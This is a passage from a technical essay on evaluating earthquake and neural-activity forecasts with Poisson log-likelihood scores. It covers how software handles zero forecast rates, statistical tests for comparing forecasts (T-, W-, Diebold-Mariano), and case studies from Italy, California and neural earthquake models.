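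These defaults are harmless for expected counts anywhere near 1, but they can matter for short-term earthquake forecasts. The uniform forecast for California of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ earthquakes per cell over five years is equivalent to 7 × 10⁻⁸ per day. Earthquakes one unit of magnitude larger are about ten times rarer, so their daily rate is 7 × 10⁻⁹. That is below PyTorch's default, so a forecaster would get the best expected score by reporting zero. A user can avoid the problem by entering the logarithm of the expected count, because PyTorch then doesn't use `eps`.

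NeMoS, a package for modelling the activity of neurons, clips the predicted rate before computing either term, so its score stays proper. But its floor is the machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the computer can represent at the precision used. In single precision the floor is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and an event where the predicted rate was zero lowers the log-likelihood by 15.9 nats. In double precision it is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the same event lowers the log-likelihood by 36.0 nats. Rerunning an evaluation in higher precision could therefore change the ranking of two models.

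The package's deviance, a related measure of fit, has no such floor on the predicted rate. If an event occurs in a bin with a predicted rate of zero, the log-likelihood is finite but the deviance is infinite.

Particle physicists have the same problem with simulated expectations. *Source code for pisa.utils.stats*, from the software for IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole, replaces zeros in the expected values with a small positive number before it calculates the Poisson log-likelihood. The code overwrites the expected values, so both terms of the log-likelihood use the replacement.

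The Neural Latents Benchmark compares models of neural activity on seven datasets. Its scoring code replaces rates of exactly zero with 10⁻⁹ but leaves all positive rates unchanged, even those below 10⁻⁹. A spike therefore lowers the score by 20.7 nats if the forecast for its time bin was zero and by 27.6 nats if the forecast was 10⁻¹², so the more extreme forecast gets the smaller penalty.

Clipping gives forecasters almost no reason to misreport. A forecast of zero is scored as 10⁻⁹, which forecasters could already report, so the best report is still the true rate *m* whenever *m* is positive. Honest reporting lowers the score only where the true rate is exactly zero, and then by 10⁻⁹ per bin.

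The value of the floor could still affect results. The Neural Latents Benchmark measures scores in bits per spike, relative to a forecast that gives each neuron its average rate. If one spike in a thousand occurs where a model forecast a rate of zero, raising the floor from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶ improves the model's score by about 0.01 bits per spike. The two best of the benchmark's original baseline models differed by 0.017 on its main dataset. The benchmark stopped accepting submissions in January 2026 and released its test data, so researchers now score their own models and need to make sure they use the same floor.

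Some code removes the penalty for forecasting zero where an event occurs. The astronomy package threeML contains a function that returns the logarithm for positive values and zero for everything else. In a Poisson score, this function would ignore any event where the forecast was zero. The event term would be zero, as if the forecast had been 1, and the mass term would subtract nothing for it.

floatCSEP, which runs earthquake forecasting experiments, masks cells with a forecast of zero in its binary log-likelihood, a score that considers only whether each cell had any earthquake. If a masked cell contributes nothing to the total, the incentive is even worse than in the Poisson case. An honest probability *p* has an expected log score of *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), which is negative for every *p* between 0 and 1. A forecaster would do better with a zero in every cell where they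 were at all unsure.

### Choosing and reporting ε

Zero rates are best dealt with before the test, when modellers can still replace them with a small baseline rate, which Khawaja and colleagues call a "water level". A scorer can check each submission and return any that contain zeros, with a reminder of the penalty if an event occurs where the forecast rate is zero. The modeller then chooses the minimum rate, and the scorer doesn't have to clip the forecast.

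If that isn't possible, as with old forecasts whose authors have moved on, clipping in both terms is the simplest safe choice. Adding ε to both the forecast and the count is also safe, and it still distinguishes forecasts below the floor. In either case, the scorer should fix ε before seeing the events. parallelproj instead sets ε to a millionth of the average observed count. In its example, the bins held millions of counts, so ε was 4.9. That is sensible for reconstructing an image, but in a forecasting contest, a floor that rises with the number of events gives slightly less weight to outcomes with many events, so the best report is slightly below the true mean.

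One can choose the floor by limiting the total expected count it adds to the forecast. When the scorer clips in both terms of the log-likelihood, an honest forecaster never loses more than this added count on average, so it should be small compared with the score differences that matter. If a difference of 1 nat would be interesting, a limit of 0.1 expected events over the whole test seems reasonable. On the global grid, that limit gives a floor of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ expected events per cell for the full test period, and an event in a cell with a forecast of zero would lower the score by 18 nats. The floor should also be below any expected count at which somebody would act on the forecast.

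Anyone publishing a clipped score should state the value of ε with its units and say which terms it affects. They should also report how many cells fell below the floor and how many events occurred in them. With clipping in both terms, a few numbers are enough for readers to try other floors themselves. Let *S*₊ be the score from the cells with positive forecasts, *n*₀ the number of events in cells with a zero, and *z* the number of those cells. As long as ε is no higher than the smallest positive forecast,

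$$S(\varepsilon) = S_+ + n_0\log\varepsilon - z\varepsilon$$

For forecast C, *S*₊ is −1.25, *n*₀ is 1 and *z* is 2. If the floor is set at κ per unit of area and time, each event's log ε becomes the log of its own cell's floor, and *z*ε becomes κ times the total volume of the cells with zeros.

The score is worth computing at several floors, say from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² in steps of a factor of 100. If *n*₀ is the same for two forecasts, the difference between their scores barely changes once the added mass is small, and their ranking doesn't depend on the floor. If *n*₀ differs, the scorer should report the value of ε at which the order changes and examine the events responsible. There will usually be only a handful, and one may have a misplaced epicentre, or a forecaster's file may have rounded small numbers to zero.

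## How are two forecasts compared, and how sure can one be of the result?

Two forecasts' Poisson scores are comparable only if both forecasts were tested on the same events over the same region and period. A forecast for a quiet year can score far better than one for a year with a large earthquake, even if the forecast for the quiet year was worse.

### Information gain per event

The usual way to report a difference is the information gain per event. For a forecast A against a reference forecast B, it is

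$$G = \frac{S(A)-S(B)}{N} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\lambda_A(x_i)}{\lambda_B(x_i)} - \frac{\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B}{N}$$

In the four-cell example, A's log-likelihood was 2.08 nats higher than B's over four events, a gain of 0.52 nats per event. Both forecasts had a total of 4, so the last term is zero and the gain depends only on the ratios of A's rate to B's at the four events, which were 2, 2, 2 and 1. Their geometric mean is e^0.52 = 1.68, so A's rate was 1.68 times B's at a typical event.

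That reading is wrong when the forecasts' expected totals differ. If we double all of A's rates, its rate at a typical event is 3.36 times B's, but the four extra expected events lower its score by one nat per observed event, so its gain over B is only 0.21 nats per event.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the reference. A decent earthquake model may gain several nats per event over a uniform map but only a few hundredths of a nat over another decent model. If two forecasts have gains over the same reference on the same events, subtracting one gain from the other cancels the reference and gives the gain of one forecast over the other.

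A scorer with many test periods should add up the score differences and then divide by the total number of events. Averaging each period's gain per event instead changes which forecast is expected to score best. If a year is equally likely to bring 2 or 10 events, the best forecast total is 6 under the Poisson score, but 3.3 under the average of yearly scores per event, because dividing by *N* gives each event in a quiet year more weight. The gain per event is also undefined for a year with no events.

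### The R-test

A gain may be due to luck, and RELM first used the R-test to judge this. The tester computes the difference *R* between the two forecasts' log-likelihoods, simulates many catalogues from forecast A, and computes *R* for each. If the observed *R* is lower than nearly all the simulated values, the test rejects A. The tester then repeats the procedure with catalogues simulated from B.

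The test can reject both forecasts. Suppose A expects 30 earthquakes in the west of a region and 10 in the east, B expects the reverse, and 20 occur in each half. The two forecasts have the same score, so *R* is zero. But if A were right, it would beat B by 22 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and the probability of a tie or worse would be below 0.1%. The same holds for B. Both forecasts fail because both are wrong, and the test does not help choose between them. If A and B were nearly identical, both would usually pass.

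The R-test therefore checks each forecast against the data, as the L-test does, but with a different statistic. One version of the test can find a significant difference where the other finds none, and Bray and Schoenberg attribute this contradiction to the change of null hypothesis between the two versions. They recall that at a meeting of the Seismological Society of America, even seismologists experienced in statistics called such results "somewhat mixed" when one model clearly had the higher likelihood.

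### The T-test and the W-test

Rhoades and colleagues proposed two replacements in 2011, and CSEP adopted them. Both ask whether the gain differs from zero, without assuming that either forecast is right. The T-test takes the log of the rate ratio at each of the *N* earthquakes and treats these values as independent draws from a normal distribution. If *s* is their standard deviation, the test compares

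$$t = \frac{G}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

with Student's *t*-distribution with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom. For A and B, *s* is 0.35 and *t* is 3.0. With only four events, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.03 to 1.07, so A's lead just misses significance.

The W-test replaces the *t*-test with Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, which uses the signs and the order of the values. The log ratios must be symmetric about their centre but need not be normal.

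Detecting a difference between two forecasts can take many events. If the log ratios have a standard deviation of 1 and the true gain is 0.25 nats, the T-test needs about 60 independent events for an even chance of detecting the gain, roughly twice the 31 events in RELM's five-year test.

The T-test estimates uncertainty only from the rates where earthquakes occurred, and neither it nor the W-test allows for the randomness of *N* itself. Suppose a modeller submits the same map twice, with expected totals of 10 and 12 earthquakes. Every log ratio is then log 1.2, so *s* is zero and the T-test assigns no uncertainty to any difference between the forecasts. Yet the larger forecast wins by 0.006 nats if 11 earthquakes occur and loses by 0.18 if 10 occur, so one earthquake more or less reverses the result. The W-test understates the uncertainty almost as badly, with a *p*-value of 0.001 for 11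 earthquakes.

Clustering causes a second problem. The T-test counts sixty neighbouring aftershocks as sixty independent results, though they come close to being one.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The Diebold-Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 for economic forecasts, compares periods instead of events. For each period *t*, the scorer computes the difference *d*ₜ between the two forecasts' total scores, including the mass terms and the periods without events. If $\bar d$ is the average over *T* periods, the test statistic is

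$$z = \sqrt{T}\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\gamma_l$$

Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_l$ is their covariance with the differences *l* periods earlier. When the two forecasts are equally good on average and *T* is large, *z* follows a standard normal distribution.

A burst of sixty aftershocks in one period now gives one large value of *d*ₜ, which increases the variance as it should. The covariances account for dependence between periods, as long as the user sets *L* high enough to cover it.

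However, the test needs many periods. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that a *T* in the low thousands is typically enough. A five-year forecast supplies only one period. A forecast with constant rates implies an expected count for each month, so the scorer could divide the five years into months, but most months would have no target earthquake.

### Five models for Italy

The fullest example of such a comparison is the Italian study by Brehmer and colleagues, which compares seven-day forecasts for 8,993 cells. Italy's operational system issues a forecast every midnight and after each earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. The study uses only the 5,514 midnight forecasts, which gives almost 50 million expected counts per model.

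LM and FCM (called FMC in the earlier comparison) are versions of ETAS. LG belongs to a different family, short-term earthquake probability models. SMA and LRWA are weighted averages of these three models. SMA's weights come from the models' past log-likelihoods, and LRWA's come from a logistic regression. The scores below are penalties, so lower is better. They come from a corrected analysis that reassigned earthquakes lying exactly on cell boundaries.

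| Model | Poisson penalty | Quadratic penalty | Gain over LM (nats per earthquake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRWA | 2.69 | 0.8421 | 0.053 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 | 0 |
| SMA | 2.73 | 0.8437 | −0.061 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 | −0.253 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 | −0.925 |

A new seven-day window began every day, so each earthquake fell in seven windows, and the study's count of 1,834 target earthquakes is 262 earthquakes counted seven times. This repetition doesn't affect the gain per earthquake, because it multiplies both the score difference and the count. But it does inflate the total score difference, which is 464 nats in LM's favor over FCM and would be about 66 with one set of windows without overlap.

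The repetition also distorts the T-test, which assumes 1,834 independent results. The table gives the T-statistic for all windows and for the windows starting on Mondays, which don't overlap. It also gives the Diebold-Mariano statistic for all windows, with *L* = 6.

| Comparison | T-test, all windows | T-test, Mondays | Diebold-Mariano | One-sided *p*, Diebold-Mariano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRWA over LM | 5.3 | 1.9 | 1.17 | 0.12 |
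| LM over SMA | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| LM over FCM | 11.4 | 4.7 | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| LM over LG | 24.0 | 8.5 | 2.45 | 0.01 |

Counting every earthquake seven times should inflate the T-test's statistic by a factor of about √7, or 2.6, which is consistent with the factors of 2.4 to 2.8 between the first two columns. Even without overlap, the evidence for LM's lead over FCM is overwhelming under the T-test but inconclusive under the Diebold-Mariano test.

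Seven of the ten possible pairs differ significantly under the Diebold-Mariano test. The exceptions are LM's comparisons with LRWA, SMA and FCM. SMA's lead over FCM is significant (*z* = 2.46) even though it is smaller than LM's. SMA is an average that includes FCM, so the difference between them fluctuates much less from day to day.

To check the tests' error rates, Brehmer and colleagues built two artificial forecasts that are equally good by construction. Every day, a coin toss gave one of them FCM's forecast and the other LG's. They repeated this 400 times and tested each pair at the 10% level, so a valid test should have rejected the hypothesis of equal skill about 40 times. The T-test rejected it 186 times (46.5%), and 212 times (53%) with Monday windows only. The Diebold-Mariano test's *p*-values were close to uniform, as they should be, and in all 400 repetitions the test found LM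 better than either artificial forecast.

Removing the overlap didn't help the T-test because the earthquakes were still clustered. The T-test treats fifty earthquakes in a week as fifty separate results, even though a single coin toss decides which forecast gets the credit for all of them.

The experiment is less informative about how the test handles overlapping windows. Because the tosses are independent, the daily differences between the two mixtures are uncorrelated even though their windows overlap, so there is no correlation for the test's covariance terms to correct. Differences between real models can keep the same sign throughout an aftershock sequence, which may last months. With *L* = 6, the test allows for the days that windows share but not for this longer dependence, so its *p*-values for the Italian models may still be somewhat too small.

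### Why the quadratic score prefers LM

LM issues the highest forecasts of the five. It usually scores worst in weeks without a target earthquake and often best in weeks with one. LRWA does well over a wider range of expected counts.

The quadratic score depends almost entirely on the busiest cells. If five earthquakes strike a cell, raising the forecast from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the quadratic penalty by 0.97 and the Poisson penalty by 3.4. If one earthquake strikes a quiet cell, raising the forecast from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ lowers the quadratic penalty by only 0.0002 but the Poisson penalty by 2.3.

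Brehmer and colleagues use a Murphy diagram, which plots each model's average penalty at every decision threshold. LM stands out at the higher thresholds, which carry more weight under the quadratic score than under the Poisson score. But each of the five models has the lowest average penalty at some threshold, so no model would rank first under every proper score.

They also measured how much of each model's penalty came from miscalibration and how much from poor discrimination, where discrimination is the ability to tell dangerous places and weeks from safe ones. They replaced the forecasts with recalibrated ones, which keep the same order but match the average observed counts. The improvement in score measures miscalibration, and the margin by which the recalibrated forecasts beat a constant forecast measures discrimination. When they scored each cell separately, LG's main fault was poor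 discrimination, and it did worst during the central Italian sequences of 2009 and 2016. When they scored only the total for all of Italy, the ranking stayed the same, but LG's main fault was miscalibration.

### Mapping the score difference

The Poisson score is a sum over cells, so the difference between two forecasts' scores is also a sum over cells. A map of the cell differences shows where one forecast scored higher than the other. For A and B, the four cells contribute 1.08, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 nats, which add up to 2.08.

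Contributions from cells with events should be interpreted differently from those of empty cells. Cell 1 contributes because A put a higher rate where events occurred. Cells 3 and 4 were empty, and in an empty cell the forecast with the lower rate always scores higher. Small gains over a large area may therefore mean only that one model forecasts fewer events there and none have occurred yet.

On the Italian maps, LM does better than FCM, SMA and LG in central Italy. In areas with less seismicity, FCM does better than LM, as a model with lower forecasts would, but LG still does worse than LM. The difference between LM and LRWA varies in sign across the map. Brehmer and colleagues advise using these maps only for diagnosis, because neighbouring cells depend strongly on one another and testing thousands of cells would produce many false positives.

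### Forty earthquakes in California

Italy had thousands of forecast periods, but long-term forecasts are tested on far less evidence. Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested 22 forecasts against the 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 and above in the Californian test region from 2011 to 2020. Six were original RELM forecasts and 16 were hybrids, which multiply the rates of Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson's smoothed-seismicity forecast, HKJ, by a function of one or more other models. Rhoades and colleagues had fitted the hybrids to the earthquakes of RELM's original five years.

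On the earthquakes used for fitting, hybrids with three of the other models had gained roughly 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 nats per earthquake over HKJ, after a penalty for the fitted parameters. On the new earthquakes, the same three hybrids scored 0.42, 0.71 and 0.68 nats per earthquake below HKJ, and none of the 22 forecasts significantly beat HKJ.

Bayona and colleagues suggest that the fits were unstable because they used so few earthquakes, and that the lack of large earthquakes on the major faults favoured HKJ over models that use fault or deformation data. Multiplication can also worsen the forecast in cells where it is already poor. Where the second model has a low rate, the hybrid's rate tends to fall below HKJ's, and an earthquake there greatly lowers the hybrid's log-likelihood.

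These results came from the T-test, applied to data with several clusters. The T-test tends to produce too many significant differences, so the result that no model was significantly better than HKJ is fairly reliable, but the results that some models were significantly worse are less certain. The hybrid that had gained 0.5 nats covers only southern California, where the new test had 13 target earthquakes.

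### Scoring whether a cell had any earthquake

A few clusters strongly influenced the Californian scores. In December 2016, three earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 to 5.6 struck near Hawthorne, Nevada, within one cell. HKJ's Poisson log-likelihood for that cell was about −20. Bayona and colleagues therefore also used a binary score. For an expected count *m*, it is

$$\log\left(1-e^{-m}\right)\ \text{if any event occurred},\qquad -m\ \text{if none did}$$

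HKJ's binary score for the Hawthorne cell was about −6. The Poisson formula multiplies that −6 by three and subtracts log 3!, which accounts for the −20. Across the whole map, the six cells with more than one earthquake made up 39% of HKJ's total under the Poisson formula and 18% under the binary one.

However, the comparisons between models barely changed. The T-test uses bins of place and magnitude, and the 40 earthquakes fell in 39 bins, so the binary score had almost nothing to merge. The binary score would matter more with larger cells, longer periods or a lower minimum magnitude. It also can't merge aftershocks in neighbouring cells.

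The binary score also assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution, because it converts an expected count *m* into a probability through 1 − e⁻ᵐ. The ordinary Poisson score does not need this assumption. In the earlier cell where mainshocks set off aftershocks, the true expected count is 2 and the chance of an empty cell is e⁻¹. The binary score is best on average at *m* = 1, so a forecaster scores better by reporting half the true expected count. To avoid this, the scorer should ask forecasters directly for the probability of at least one earthquake.

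### Neural models against ETAS

Neural models could learn patterns that ETAS leaves out, such as aftershocks that line up along a fault, but whether a test shows this depends on its data and on which models it compares. Many neural models were tested on a benchmark of earthquakes in Japan from 1990 to 2020 that excluded November 2010 to December 2011, and so left out the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake. The benchmark also alternated training and test periods, so a model could be trained on aftershocks of earthquakes in its test periods. *EarthquakeNPP* criticises both choices and the lack of any comparison with ETAS. In its own Californian datasets, the test period comes after the training period.

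In the 2026 version of *EarthquakeNPP*, none of the five neural models tested outperformed ETAS. The three that provide a likelihood came close to ETAS on the temporal part of the score and in some cases did marginally better, but ETAS had the better spatial score on every dataset. The neural models did worst during large sequences and in the most active areas, and best in quiet periods, when they could follow changes in the background rate, which ETAS assumes is constant.

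The other two models only produce simulations, so the benchmark checks 10,000 simulated sequences a day against the events that occurred. ETAS had the highest pass rate on every dataset and test that the models shared. For all of California, it passed the spatial test on 92% of days, compared with 89% and 69% for the neural models. These tests compare each model with the observations, not directly with the other models.

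ETAS had more information than the neural models. It uses the magnitude of every past earthquake, while the neural models received no magnitudes, and two of them used only the 20 most recent events. The results therefore show that these implementations perform worse than ETAS, but not that a neural model with the same information would.

Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, reports better results with QuakeGen, a diffusion model, which is the kind of network behind many image generators. Given maps of recent activity, QuakeGen generates whole maps of future earthquake counts rather than a rate that changes with each event. The average of many generated maps is the forecast of expected counts.

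Zhu compared QuakeGen with the Reasenberg-Jones model, which the United States Geological Survey uses for its aftershock forecasts, on 80 mainshocks around the world in 2024 and 2025. QuakeGen was given the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks. For two areas of southern California, Zhu compared QuakeGen with ETAS. The table gives the median spatial information gain over a uniform map, in nats per earthquake.

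| Forecast | QuakeGen | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Aftershocks, 3 hours | 3.65 | 2.23 (Reasenberg-Jones) |
| Aftershocks, 48 hours | 2.28 | 1.54 (Reasenberg-Jones) |
| Aftershocks, 30 days | 1.64 | 0.99 (Reasenberg-Jones) |
| Southern California, 1 day | 1.66 | 1.49 (ETAS) |
| Southern California, 7 days | 1.64 | 1.33 (ETAS) |

QuakeGen's lead over Reasenberg-Jones is large at every horizon, plausibly because Reasenberg-Jones spreads aftershocks in round halos, while QuakeGen infers the fault's direction from the first few aftershocks. After the magnitude 7.5 Noto earthquake in Japan, QuakeGen reproduced a band of aftershocks about 150 km long. The count forecasts are harder to compare because Zhu kept only sequences with at least 100 aftershocks. QuakeGen trained on sequences chosen in the same way, so it could learn to forecast high counts. Reasenberg-Jones, with its standard settings, doesn't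 have that advantage.

Zhu describes the Californian result as a match with ETAS, and two limitations of his ETAS forecast are reasons not to read more into the figures. The forecast includes the direct aftershocks of earthquakes that occurred before it begins, but not the aftershocks that new earthquakes trigger within the window. This omission probably explains why its median total falls from 80% of the observed number over one day to 63% over seven. Zhu also uses the ETAS rate at the centre of each 1.25 km cell to represent the whole cell. If the model's distances are in kilometres, the peak around a magnitude 1 earthquake near the Salton Sea has a core only about 70 metres wide, so using the central rate could badly distort the map. Integrating the ETAS rate over each cell, simulating the later aftershocks and applying a Diebold-Mariano test to the daily score differences would make the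 comparison much more informative.
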